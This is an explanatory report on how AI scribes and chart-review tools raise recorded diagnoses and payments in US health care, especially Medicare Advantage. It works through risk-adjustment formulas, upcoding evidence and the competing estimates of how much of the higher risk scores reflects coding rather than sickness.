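# Evaluating AI when its measured benefit also sets what its user is paid

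## What does it mean to be paid on an AI's measured benefit?

Hospitals, health insurers and software companies publish numbers such as diagnoses found, hours saved or test scores to show that an artificial intelligence (AI) system works. Some of them are paid according to those numbers. In American health care, a law or contract often sets the payment by formula, so an organisation that reports more illness collects more money. A rise in the number may come from a real improvement, better record-keeping, mistakes or lies, and unless someone checks, the payment is the same in every case. Economists and social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s.

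Riverside Health, a health system in Virginia, is a typical case. In May 2024 it began using Abridge, an AI scribe (software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note). A year later it reported that its clinicians were documenting 14 percent more "HCC diagnoses" per visit. An HCC, or hierarchical condition category, is a group of diagnoses that adds a fixed amount to a patient's risk score. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private health plans a monthly sum per member to cover older patients. A higher risk score raises the payment to the plan, and some of that money may reach the clinic through its contract. Charles Frazier, Riverside's chief medical information and innovation officer, said that finding more of these conditions leads to more accurate reimbursement and to care plans that suit patients better (MedCity News, 2025). Abridge credits "more accurate documentation"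 with higher revenues and a return several times the cost of the software.

The figures come from Riverside's own analysis of 65 clinicians' documentation across 157,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Virginia system sees improved clinician, patient experiences with Abridge partnership*. The analysis also found an 11 percent rise in work relative value units, a measure of clinicians' effort that helps set their pay, and a 55 percent fall in burnout in staff surveys. Unlike the other two results, the fall in burnout was self-reported, but no payment formula rewards it.

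An AI system's measured benefit is the number reported as showing what the system achieved, such as Riverside's 14 percent. The payment basis is the quantity used to calculate a payment under a law or contract. At Riverside the two overlap almost completely. A real gain is an improvement, caused by the AI, in what the number is meant to measure. Metric inflation is a rise in the number without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. Sometimes the number is linked to money less directly than through a formula. Few contracts pay an AI developer per point on a benchmark (a standard test of AI models), but customers and investors look at the scores.

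### Four ways for the number to rise

Suppose a clinic reports more cases of kidney disease than it did last year. Let $N$ be the number of patients it counts, $p$ the share of them who have the disease, $s$ the share of true cases that its records contain, and $f$ the share of patients without the disease whose records wrongly show it. The number of recorded cases is then

$$R = N\,[\,p\,s + (1-p)\,f\,]$$

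and it can rise in four ways:

- The thing itself changes: more patients fall ill, and $p$ goes up.
- True facts that used to go unrecorded now enter the record, so $s$ goes up. This is the completeness effect.
- False or unsupported facts enter the record, so $f$ goes up. This is overstatement.
- The clinic counts different people. That changes $N$ and usually $p$ as well, since the patients who join or leave the count tend to differ from those who stay.

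In a hypothetical clinic, 200 of the 1,000 patients have kidney disease. Before the clinic uses the AI, 120 of the 200 have the diagnosis in their records, and no one is wrongly recorded as having it. With the AI, 190 patients have the diagnosis in their records, 170 correctly and 20 wrongly.

| | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have kidney disease | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with a recorded diagnosis | 120 | 190 |
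| Correct records | 120 | 170 |
| Wrong records | 0 | 20 |
| True cases missing from the records | 80 | 30 |

Recorded disease rises by 58 percent, although nobody's health has changed. Of the 70 extra records, 50 are true cases that were previously missing, which raises the share of true cases that are recorded from 60 to 85 percent. The other 20 are overstatement.

The clinic can truthfully say that its software records 58 percent more kidney disease, but that figure is of little use to a buyer because more than a quarter of the added diagnoses are wrong. It can also say that its records now contain 85 percent of true cases, up from 60, which is a real gain if the claim is about records. That claim should be reported with the error rate, since every recorded diagnosis used to be right and about one in ten is now wrong. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit office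 of the US Congress, lists both patient harm and mistaken payment among the possible results of inaccurate notes and codes.

The table doesn't show whether the software detects kidney disease that doctors miss. If doctors were already treating the 50 newly recorded patients and had never entered the code, the software detected nothing. If abnormal blood tests were sitting unread in the files, it may have detected many missed cases, and treatment might follow. A claim that patients are healthier would need later evidence about their kidneys. Anyone who bases payment on the raw count might conclude that patients have become sicker, which is false.

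Totals can also mislead because wrong records offset missing ones. The clinic now records 190 cases where 200 exist, but 20 of those records are wrong and 30 real cases are missing. Comparing only the totals would suggest 95 percent accuracy.

We know the true figure of 200 in the invented clinic because we set it. A real payer, or a reader of a press release, sees only $R$ and cannot work out four unknowns from one number. Any of four changes could produce a 14 percent rise, the size Riverside reported, from the invented clinic's starting point. The share of true cases that are recorded could have gone from 60 to about 68 percent. The disease could have become more common, going from 20 to about 23 percent of patients, while record-keeping stayed the same. The clinic could have wrongly diagnosed about 2 percent of the patients without the disease. Or, if it reports cases per patient, it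 could have dropped 123 patients with no recorded disease from the count. To tell these apart, someone has to re-examine patients or reread charts.

### Why the completeness effect causes the argument

The dispute is over paying more for true diagnoses that clinicians used to leave out. Nobody defends overstating how sick patients are, and few people object to paying more for patients who really are sicker. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of US insurers, estimates that AI-backed billing tools cost it about $942 million over two years, with no matching increase in treatment.

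People disagree partly about what the number should measure. Fuller notes are a real gain if it measures the quality of a clinic's notes, but the same rise may be pure metric inflation if it is supposed to measure detection, care or health. Insurers complain of this kind of inflation. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of a patient admitted with a stroke whose record also lists kidney disease. The extra diagnosis lets the hospital bill more, and insurers object when the patient gets no treatment for it.

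The other part is about price. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute on a workshop with insurers, hospitals and developers, warns that faster growth in coding would raise health costs "even if accurate". This can happen when the payer has set its price to allow for unrecorded cases. Suppose kidney disease requires $600 of extra care per ill patient in the invented clinic, or $120,000 for all 200. Only 120 cases were recorded, so the payer set a price of $1,000 per recorded case to cover the total. When the AI raises the number of correct records to 170, the clinic collects $170,000 for the same patients and the same care, which is $50,000 more than before. The 20 wrong records add a further $20,000, less than half the increase from accurate coding.

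Now suppose the payer had set the price at $600 per case. Before the AI, the clinic received $72,000 for care that cost $120,000. With 170 correct records it receives $102,000, which is still less than the cost. Here the vendors are right, and the AI is reducing an underpayment. Testing the AI's accuracy can't distinguish this situation from the previous one, because the difference is in how the price was set.

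The evidence each side offers is weaker than it looks. AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), from the American Hospital Association, attributes the growth in coding largely to older and sicker patients and to easier cases moving out of hospitals. It cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are. But the index averages the price weights of a hospital's stays, and those weights depend on recorded diagnoses, so fuller coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. The insurers' test, whether treatment rose along with diagnoses, is better because it uses evidence other than the codes. But it could miss a true complication that calls for closer monitoring by nurses, which a fixed price per stay covers and a claim may barely show.

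Researchers without a product to sell have the same problem. In one study, physicians with an AI scribe gained 1.81 relative value units a week, but the researchers could not tell whether the gain came from extra services or fuller coding, according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the 1970s explain why a number that describes something well may stop doing so once money depends on it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the first at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper republished in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*. Central banks had picked whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily and tried to steer by it, but the relationship broke down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's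 Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure falls on it "for control purposes". Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a harsher conclusion. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that such an indicator also tends to distort the social process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana who were paid for pupils' gains in test scores taught them the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test.

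Goodhart meant his remark as a joke, and the popular version ("When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") is a later restatement by Marilyn Strathern. His own account, reprinted in *Goodhart's law* (2018), adds that an authority that sets a target often wants to show that it met the target, and may hold back from stopping manipulation it notices. The organisation that pays is therefore not always a reliable check on the measure.

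### Fraud, optimisation and error

Upcoding means recording more diagnoses or services, or more serious ones, than the facts support, whether or not anyone intends it. It is fraud when someone knowingly enters a false diagnosis to collect money. Courts and prosecutors deal with fraud, and both hospitals and insurers face accusations of it. AHA notes that one insurer settled a federal lawsuit over upcoding allegations in March 2026 and that Massachusetts sued another in May.

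In lawful optimisation, a clinic may buy software that prompts the doctor about every condition that affects payment and no others. Each new entry can be true. PHTI attributes this practice to the billing process, which gives providers a reason to document as completely as possible. Optimisation mostly produces a completeness effect, but it can also change which patients the clinic counts, if the clinic tries harder to bring in those whose visits pay.

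Honest errors occur when the software mishears a sentence or suggests a wrong code that a tired clinician accepts. GAO notes that these errors can lower payments as well as raise them. They may not stay balanced for long, because a clinic has a reason to look for mistakes that lose it revenue, while mistakes that bring in money can go uncorrected for years without anyone intending it.

An evaluator who wants to know what the AI achieved does not need to know why a record is wrong. The 20 wrong records in the invented clinic inflate the count by 20 whether a manager planned them, a setting encouraged them or a microphone caused them, and the formula for $R$ has no term for motive. Waiting for proof of intent would also leave most metric inflation unexamined, since optimisation involves no lie to prove. Motive does matter for punishment, and it matters for prediction because someone who inflates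 a number on purpose will adapt to an audit.

### Who gains from a high number, and who from a low one

The user of the AI usually gains when its measured benefit is high. The vendor also gains, because it can use the increase to market its product. Abridge's claims for Riverside are one example, and Axios reported another, a case study that credited Suki, another AI scribe, with as much as $1,000 in extra monthly revenue per provider. The developer of the underlying model gains when higher scores attract customers.

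The payer gains when the measured figure is low. Elevance Health and Centene, two large insurers, told their investors that aggressive coding by providers was hurting their results, according to Gale (2025), in *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates*. Advisory Board (2026) described insurers' programmes that flag unusual bills for the two most expensive levels of office visit and pay them one level lower, about $50 less per visit. AHA objects that such programmes often cut the payment without anyone reading the medical record. If so, they reduce correct bills along with inflated ones, and the resulting lower spending is no better as evidence than the higher spending was.

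Estimates of how much AI adds to costs come from parties with the same interests. HFMA (2026), the association of US health care finance managers, reported an estimate of $2.3 billion over three years from Blue Health Intelligence, a data partner of the insurers' own association. It also cited a provider-side expert who interpreted the increase as more accurate documentation. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* makes a narrower claim than the headline figures suggest, attributing only about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member to more intensive coding without more care.

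An insurer that runs a Medicare Advantage plan collects more from the government when its members' records show more disease, and pays hospitals less when those records show less. AHA accuses insurers of wanting it "both ways". AHA speaks for the hospitals that bill those insurers, so it has its own reason to press the point, but the incentive it describes is real. An evaluator therefore needs to know which payment a number affects and who receives that payment. The evaluator should check a hospital's figure for diagnoses that the patients do not have, and an insurer's estimate of upcoding for care that its claims data missed.

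## How does a recorded diagnosis become money in Medicare Advantage?

Medicare will pay Medicare Advantage plans about $615 billion in 2026, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a chapter in the annual report of MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare payment. A plan receives a monthly sum for each member, regardless of how much care the member uses. If the sum were the same for everyone, a plan could profit by enrolling healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Medicare therefore pays more for members it expects to need more care, judging this largely from diagnoses the plan itself submits.

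### From a diagnosis code to a monthly sum

Each plan first submits a bid, the amount it expects to need to cover a member of average health. The law sets a ceiling on what Medicare will pay in each county, between 95 and 115 percent of what traditional Medicare spends there per person, before any bonus for quality. Nearly all plans bid below their ceiling, and Medicare pays them the bid plus a rebate, usually 65 or 70 percent of the gap between the two. Plans must put the rebate towards extra benefits, such as dental care, lower charges or lower premiums, though they may use some of it for administration and profit. The rebate averages $2,660 per member in 2026.

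The bid and the rebate together make up the base rate, $B$. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, multiplies it by the member's risk score:

$$\text{payment} = B \times \frac{a + \sum_k c_k}{n} \times (1 - 0.059)$$

The factor $a$ reflects age, sex and a few other facts, such as whether the member lives in an institution. Each $c_k$ is the factor for one condition category in the member's records, or for a combination of conditions that costs more than the same conditions would separately. CMS estimates all these factors from the claims of people in traditional Medicare. Average scores drift after the year of data used to estimate the model, so CMS divides every score by a normalisation factor, $n$, to bring the average back to 1. Finally, it takes off 5.9 percent, because plans record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do. Congress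 set 5.9 percent as the minimum, and CMS has never gone above it.

Two rules limit how much a new diagnosis code adds to a plan's payment. When a member has several diagnoses in the same family, only the most serious counts. Kidney disease has four categories, and a plan that is paid for a member's stage 4 diagnosis gets nothing more for a stage 3 one. Diagnoses also count for only one year. Those from 2025 set the payment for 2026, so a plan has to record even a lifelong illness again every year to keep being paid for it. MedPAC estimates that the 20 most common categories in Medicare Advantage are worth an average of about $3,400 a year each.

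*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, uses an imaginary member to show how coding affects payment. Mr Smith is 73, lives at home, and received treatment last year for type 2 diabetes and heart failure. His plan gets $12,000 a year for a member with a risk score of 1. In one version, the plan codes him as traditional Medicare would. In the other, someone at the plan rereads his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

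| | Coded as in traditional Medicare | After the chart review |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | none | 0.186 |
| Sum | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| After dividing by 1.067 | 0.969 | 1.143 |
| After the 5.9 percent reduction | 0.912 | 1.076 |
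| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |

(KFF prints the heart failure factor as 0.336, but only 0.360 produces its total of 1.034.)

Recording Mr Smith's obesity, a true diagnosis, raises the payment by $1,968, or 18 percent. His weight has not changed, and he receives no additional care in the example. The statutory reduction does little to restrain this. It costs the plan $686 when the plan codes him as traditional Medicare would, and the obesity code adds almost three times that amount.

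### How diagnoses get into the record

Most diagnoses arrive on ordinary claims from doctors and hospitals. CMS accepts a diagnosis only if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face visit with a clinician, and the medical record has to support it. Plans can still influence what doctors write. Some send doctors a form listing conditions they suspect, such as diabetes in a member who fills insulin prescriptions, and pay them for completing the form or for each diagnosis code that results. Others pay a medical group a percentage of the plan's own revenue, so the group earns more when risk scores rise.

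In a working paper that MedPAC cites, Meyers and colleagues tracked patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices, many of which have contracts of this type. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five. Neither their use of care nor the scores that the researchers derived from prescriptions rose to match. The prescription score is an audit measure, meaning a second measure of the same thing with no effect on anyone's pay. It should have risen too if the patients had become sicker.

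A health risk assessment is a questionnaire about a member's health that a clinician goes through at a yearly check-up or on a home visit the plan arranges. It can reveal an untreated illness, but it can also lead the clinician to record an old illness the patient recalls as a current diagnosis. Insurers often reward members for completing one, as KFF reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Often Use Rewards and Incentives to Encourage Enrollees*. MedPAC found 5.7 million condition categories that appeared on an assessment in 2022 but on no record of treatment that year. These were a third of all the categories that the assessments identified, and plans received about $15 billion for them in 2023.

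About a fifth of that money came from home visits. The inspector general of the US health department examined diagnoses that appeared only on home assessments or related chart reviews. UnitedHealth Group had about 28 percent of Medicare Advantage members in 2022 but received roughly two-thirds of the payments from these diagnoses, according to the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth Group tops list of Medicare Advantage insurers receiving billions*. The company answered that the vast majority of diagnoses added on such visits do not raise its payments, but the minority that do could still be worth billions.

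In a chart review, the insurer searches doctors' existing medical records for diagnoses missing from the claims. A review is linked if it ties the diagnosis to a particular visit and unlinked if it does not. Unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, so the CMS decision to stop counting them from 2027 leaves most of the practice in place.

KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2025) measures how often chart reviews raise payments, using a 20 percent sample of the 2022 records that plans sent to CMS. The researchers counted a diagnosis as added by chart review only if it put the member in a new paying category and appeared on no other record, including any health risk assessment. By this test, chart reviews raised the payment for 17 percent of members. The share was 26 percent at Centene, 23 percent at UnitedHealth,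 9 percent at Humana and 4 percent at Kaiser.

Chart reviews removed a condition that raises payment for just over 1 percent of members. Under-recording may be more common than over-recording, and KFF may have missed some deletions because it left out cases in which an insurer replaced a whole record. But when the inspector general audited types of diagnosis that it considered high-risk, medical records did not support 70 percent of the diagnoses. Kaiser removed conditions for almost as many members as it added them for, which suggests that the imbalance at other insurers is partly a choice. The Justice Department has sued several insurers, alleging that they searched charts for codes to add and left invalid ones in place.

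Some insurers use AI to read patients' charts, and some use it earlier, to choose which charts to review. MedPAC reports that some plans and vendors appear to favour charts that are likely to bring in revenue, and use AI to find them more accurately. Every diagnosis found through a chart-selection tool could be true and the records could still be skewed towards diagnoses that raise payment, because nobody reviews the charts in which a correction would lower the insurer's payment. An evaluator can't judge such a tool from a count of the diagnoses found, and would also need to know what it was told to look for and how many codes were removed as a result.

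### The Senate staff report on UnitedHealth

In January 2026 the majority staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee published a report on how UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, collects diagnoses. The committee's *Grassley Pushes for Answers on UnitedHealth Group's Medicare Advantage Billing Practices* describes a February 2025 letter to the company from its chair, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Among other things, he asked how UnitedHealth gets a member's own doctor to confirm a new diagnosis and makes sure that treatment follows. The company handed over more than 50,000 pages of training materials, policies, software documentation and audit tools.

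The staff concluded that UnitedHealth captures more diagnoses than any other Medicare Advantage insurer. Healthcare Dive reports that the company sends nurses to members' homes, employs coders to review charts a second time, and pays outside clinicians to check for particular diseases, and that many doctors enter diagnoses through software it controls. Tozzi and Willmer add in *UnitedHealth used 'aggressive' Medicare strategy, Senate report says* that AI assists this workforce.

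The more telling part concerns the threshold for a diagnosis. The staff examined 20 conditions, listed in Murphy's *Grassley Report of UnitedHealth Group takes aim at these 20 diagnoses*, and morbid obesity is among them. Several examples come from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth’s Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage System*:

- UnitedHealth told clinicians to diagnose physical dependence in patients who take opioids exactly as prescribed, if stopping abruptly would cause withdrawal. This lets the company use codes that also cover moderate and severe opioid use disorder.
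- It taught that two of four signs, such as memory problems and an abnormal short test, are generally enough to diagnose dementia. The Alzheimer's Association recommends a full evaluation after a positive screening.
- Its software could fill in a diagnosis of alcohol dependence automatically. Its guidance was to record past dependence as "in remission", so an error that a doctor failed to correct could stay with the patient for good.

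In terms of the kidney clinic example, a lower threshold raises both $s$, the share of true cases on record, and $f$, the share of healthy people with a wrong diagnosis. The staff report doesn't show by how much, because the staff studied what UnitedHealth told clinicians to do, not how many patients ended up with a diagnosis they should not have. The staff accept that much of the extra coding at well-resourced insurers is "likely clinically appropriate", as quoted in *UnitedHealth Group used ‘aggressive strategies’ to maximize MA payments, Senate report says*, an article from ACDIS, a trade association for clinical documentation specialists.

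There is better evidence that coding follows payment. Nurse practitioners on UnitedHealth's home visits used a device called QuantaFlo to test for peripheral artery disease. Becker's *Senate finds UnitedHealth used ‘aggressive strategies’ in Medicare Advantage* reports that a company lawyer told a Senate committee that UnitedHealth stopped using the device after Medicare changed its rules. CMS removed dementia from the payment model in 2014, partly over fears of upcoding, and restored it in 2020. New dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage then rose by 11.5 percent relative to traditional Medicare.

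UnitedHealth disputes the Senate staff's account. It told reporters that its programmes comply with CMS requirements and that government audits have shown "sustained adherence to regulatory standards". UnitedHealth Group also argues on its website that, without risk adjustment, plans would have strong reasons to avoid sick patients. This is correct, and the Senate staff do not deny it.

Later evidence is mixed. In July, UnitedHealth announced that an external review had found support in patients' medical records for almost 97 percent of the diagnoses from its home visits (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). In September, the inspector general published audits of one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan in Wisconsin. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans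 of upcoding*, put the two plans' combined overpayments at almost $180 million over two years. That weakens the company's argument based on government audits, though the total doesn't show UnitedHealthcare's share.

Even if the 97 percent figure is exactly right, it measures only whether the code agrees with the chart, which is narrower than what the Senate staff asked. If a clinician has followed the company's guidance on opioids, the chart will contain the company's version of the diagnosis and the code will match it.

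### Why accurate coding can still overpay

As with the kidney clinic, accurate codes can bring in too much money when the payer has already allowed for unrecorded cases. Medicare's formula allows for them because CMS estimates it from traditional Medicare, where many diagnoses go unrecorded because doctors are mostly paid by procedure and gain little from listing every illness. As MedPAC explains, the cost of treating an unrecorded illness is counted in the spending of people who appear not to have it, which raises other parts of the formula.

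In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in traditional Medicare, 800 cost $10,000 each and 200 have a condition that raises their cost to $15,000 each, for a total of $11 million. Doctors have recorded the condition for only 120 of the 200.

CMS sees 120 people with the diagnosis, who cost $15,000 each, and 880 without it. Those 880 include 80 unrecorded cases, whose extra $400,000 raises the group's average cost to $10,455. CMS estimates the price of the condition as the difference between the two averages, $4,545. Paying $10,455 for everyone and another $4,545 for each of the 120 recorded cases comes to $11 million, which equals the total cost of all 1,000 people. The formula is therefore right on average for people coded in the traditional way, although its base price is too high and its price for the condition is too low.

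Now the same 1,000 people join a plan that records all 200 cases truthfully. Medicare pays $10,455 per person plus $4,545 for each of the 200 cases, about $11.36 million in total. The payment is 3.3 percent too high, though nobody's illness or care has changed.

The price of the condition is actually below its true cost of $5,000, so it might look as though the plan loses on each case it finds. The surplus comes from the basic amount. That $10,455 already includes $455 per person for unrecorded cases, and the plan collects it for all 1,000 members after it has stopped having any unrecorded cases. With $p$ for the share of people who have the condition, $s$ for the share of cases that traditional Medicare records and $c$ for the true extra cost, the estimated price is

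$$\hat{c} = c\,\frac{1-p}{1-ps}$$

and the overpayment per member, when a plan records every case, is $p(1-s)\,\hat{c}$. It disappears only when $s$ is 1, that is, when traditional Medicare also records everything.

The example assumes that unrecorded cases cost as much as recorded ones. Milder cases are probably easier to leave out, which would make the overpayment larger. If the 80 unrecorded people needed no extra care, the true total would be $10.6 million, the price would be the full $5,000, and a plan that recorded everyone would collect $11 million, or 3.8 percent too much.

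A plan might reply that finding an illness leads to treatment, which costs money. In the original example, that defence works if the plan spends an extra $4,545 on each of the 80 people with a newly recorded diagnosis. Records of care can test this. KFF's chart-review finding casts doubt on it, because by definition the added diagnoses appeared on no record of a visit that year, although some of those members may have been taking medication for the condition.

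The 5.9 percent reduction is meant to recover this kind of surplus, but it applies to every plan. A cut of 3.2 percent would bring the thorough plan in the example back to $11 million. The same cut would leave a plan with identical members that still recorded only 120 cases about $350,000 short. In the real programme, MedPAC projects that scores will remain about 4 percent too high in 2026 even after the reduction.

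### What the extra money buys

MedPAC uses three imaginary plans to show how coding affects competition. All three cover the same people, at a true cost of $900 per person per month, and bid $900. Plans A and Z code the same way and have an average risk score of 0.97. Plan B records more diagnoses and scores 1.03. Plans A and B have three and a half stars for quality. Plan Z has five, the top rating, which raises its county payment ceiling by 5 percent and its share of the gap from 65 to 70 percent.

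| Per member per month | Plan A | Plan B | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating | 3.5 stars | 3.5 stars | 5 stars |
| Risk score | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| County payment ceiling | $952 | $952 | $1,000 |
| Ceiling multiplied by risk score | $923 | $981 | $970 |
| Gap between that ceiling and the $900 bid | $23 | $81 | $70 |
| Rebate for extra benefits | $15 | $52 | $49 |

Plan B can offer more than three times the extra benefits of Plan A, and slightly more than Plan Z, which has a far better quality rating. To match Plan B without changing its coding, Plan A would have to cut its cost of care by $57 a month, or more than 6 percent, but changing its coding may be much easier.

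In Mr Smith's case the plan kept the whole $1,968 because KFF held the base rate fixed. Here the plans have built their expected scores into their bids, so Medicare keeps 35 cents of each extra dollar in Plan B's ceiling and pays the other 65 cents to the plan as a rebate. Some of the gain from coding therefore reaches members as dental cover or lower charges, which is one reason they may be happy with a plan that codes heavily. They compare the benefits on offer, but they can't tell from the brochure whether the money for those benefits came from cheaper care, better quality or a longer list of diagnoses.

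## How much of the higher risk scores is sickness, and how much is coding?

In 2021 the average Medicare Advantage member had a risk score of 1.26, while a comparable group in traditional Medicare averaged 1.07. Kronick and colleagues (2025), in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*, attributed the whole gap to coding and estimated that this coding earned plans an extra $33 billion that year, 42 percent of which went to UnitedHealth. They acknowledged that differences in health might have affected the result, and the $33 billion is an overpayment only if plan members are not sicker.

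Nobody belongs to both programmes at once, so nobody can observe the score that a plan member would have had in traditional Medicare. Let $H$ be how sick plan members really are relative to people in traditional Medicare, and $C$ how much higher plans' coding pushes the score of an equally sick person. Then

$$\frac{\text{average score in Medicare Advantage}}{\text{average score in traditional Medicare}} = H \times C$$

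CMS can calculate the left side from its own files. If it comes to 1.15, plan members might be 15 percent sicker and coded as usual, equally sick and coded 15 percent more intensively, or some mix of the two. To find $C$, researchers need evidence about health that doesn't come from the diagnoses plans are paid for. They have tried demographics, shifts in county membership, death rates and blood tests.

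### Age, sex and Medicaid status

MedPAC estimates $H$ from demographic facts alone. For 2024 it compared diagnosis-based scores, weighting both programmes to the same mix of people. Established plan members averaged 1.186 and people in traditional Medicare 1.028, a ratio of 1.153. It then scored everyone using only age, sex, residence in an institution and eligibility for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Plan members averaged 1.004 and people in traditional Medicare 1.005, so by this measure plan members were no sicker. Dividing 1.153 by the ratio of these demographic scores puts $C$ at 1.154. People new to Medicare have no diagnoses on file to inflate, and people with kidney failure come under a separate payment model. Including both groups brings MedPAC's overall estimate of the coding effect for 2024 to about 14 percent.

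The method works only if people of the same age, sex and circumstances are, on average, equally ill in the two programmes. It counts any remaining difference in health as coding, a limitation that MedPAC (2026) acknowledged in a research presentation in June. MedPAC tested the assumption by adding race and the original reason a person qualified for Medicare, such as disability, and no version moved the estimate by more than 0.7 percentage points. But those tests show only that the estimate is stable when MedPAC adds more demographic facts, and two groups can match on all of those facts and still differ in health.

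MedPAC's estimate of coding could be too high or too low. MedPAC cites a study by Newhouse and colleagues in which people who chose a private plan when they joined Medicare had adjusted death rates 30 percent lower in their first year than people who chose traditional Medicare. If plan members are healthier than their ages suggest, $H$ is below 1 and the estimate is too low.

MedPAC's estimate also depends on its modelling choices. Before it adopted the demographic method in 2023, MedPAC tracked cohorts of people matched by age, sex and length of enrolment. Revising that older method to account for more characteristics raised the estimate from 10.8 to 13.2 percent on the same data (MedPAC 2023).

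### Counties and people who switch

In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2015) avoid assuming that the two groups are equally healthy by looking at the average score of everyone in a county, across both programmes. Suppose that average would be 1.00 if traditional Medicare coded everybody. If healthy people join private plans, the average falls in the plans and rises in traditional Medicare, but the county's average is still 1.00. If the county's average goes up as more people join plans, this sorting can't be the reason.

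Membership in private plans grew quickly after 2006, and much faster in some counties than in others. When the share of a county's people in private plans rose by 10 percentage points, the county's average risk score rose by 0.64 points. That implies the same person would score 6.4 percent higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare, and 8.7 percent higher by the second year. For sickness to raise a county's average by 6.4 percent, about 39 percent of its people would have to develop diabetes, which doesn't happen in a year or two.

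People often quote the study's result as 6 to 16 percent. The range reflects different kinds of plan, not a margin of error. The 16 percent figure is for plans owned by doctors or hospitals, where the insurer has the most influence over the people who write the diagnoses.

The method works only if a county's true health stays on its existing trend while membership shifts. If plans had expanded fastest where people were getting sicker, Geruso and Layton would have mistaken illness for coding. As a check, they followed Massachusetts residents through their 65th birthdays. The difference in coding between those who later chose private plans and those who later chose traditional Medicare was steady while both groups had similar commercial insurance, then jumped once they entered Medicare. A harder problem is that doctors often treat patients from both programmes. If a plan's incentives lead a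 doctor to code everyone more fully, the county average rises by more than the gap between the two programmes. The data are also old, and plans have had many years since to improve at coding.

Another approach is to follow people who leave traditional Medicare for a plan, since comparing the same person's scores before and after the switch accounts for lasting differences in health. MedPAC reports that Jacobs and Layton (2025) did this and found that scores rose rapidly after people switched, leading to an estimate of 18.6 percent for 2021. The estimate depends on the assumption that switchers' scores would otherwise have followed the usual path. But people may switch because their health or needs have changed, and those who joined a plan at 65 have no earlier score in traditional Medicare to compare.

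Two earlier studies in MedPAC's review found that risk scores in plans grew about 1 percent a year faster than in traditional Medicare between roughly 2008 and 2015. One of them used prescriptions to adjust for health. At that rate, plan members' scores would rise about 7 percent relative to those in traditional Medicare over seven years.

### Deaths

Death rates are harder to inflate through coding than diagnoses are. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (Curto and colleagues, 2025) uses the death rates of individual plan contracts to infer how intensively each one coded. Sicker members should die more often, so a contract with high risk scores and an ordinary death rate is probably coding intensively. Estimated coding intensity averaged 8.4 percent in 2014, ranging from 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers and from 1.1 to 22.2 percent among the 20 largest contracts.

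This method relies on a steady relationship between deaths and the illnesses that the risk score covers. Many expensive conditions rarely kill, so a plan with many members who have them could look like a heavy coder. A plan that keeps its members alive longer could too, because fewer deaths would suggest healthier members. Curto and colleagues found more intensive coding in plans with high quality ratings, which could mean that good plans also code more, or that good care makes their coding look more intensive than it is.

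### Examinations and blood tests

The most direct evidence comes from a national survey that examines people and tests their blood, with no insurer involved. *Prevalence of Chronic Medical Conditions Among Medicare Advantage and Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Oseran et al., 2025) compared 2,446 survey participants aged 65 or older from 2015 to 2018, adjusting for age and sex.

| Condition | Medicare Advantage | Traditional Medicare | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
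|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 41.1% | 40.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.2) |
| High blood pressure | 70.9% | 71.0% | −0.1 (−5.8 to 5.7) |
| High cholesterol or other blood fats | 79.4% | 82.3% | −2.9 (−7.0 to 1.3) |
| Chronic kidney disease | 19.2% | 22.8% | −3.5 (−9.2 to 2.3) |
| Diabetes | 33.3% | 26.3% | 7.0 (3.3 to 10.7) |

In another 2025 study by Kronick and colleagues, which MedPAC summarises, plans reported obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare did, and stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often. The survey is small and its intervals are wide, but even at the top of those intervals, obesity would be only about 15 percent more common among plan members, and kidney disease about 10 percent.

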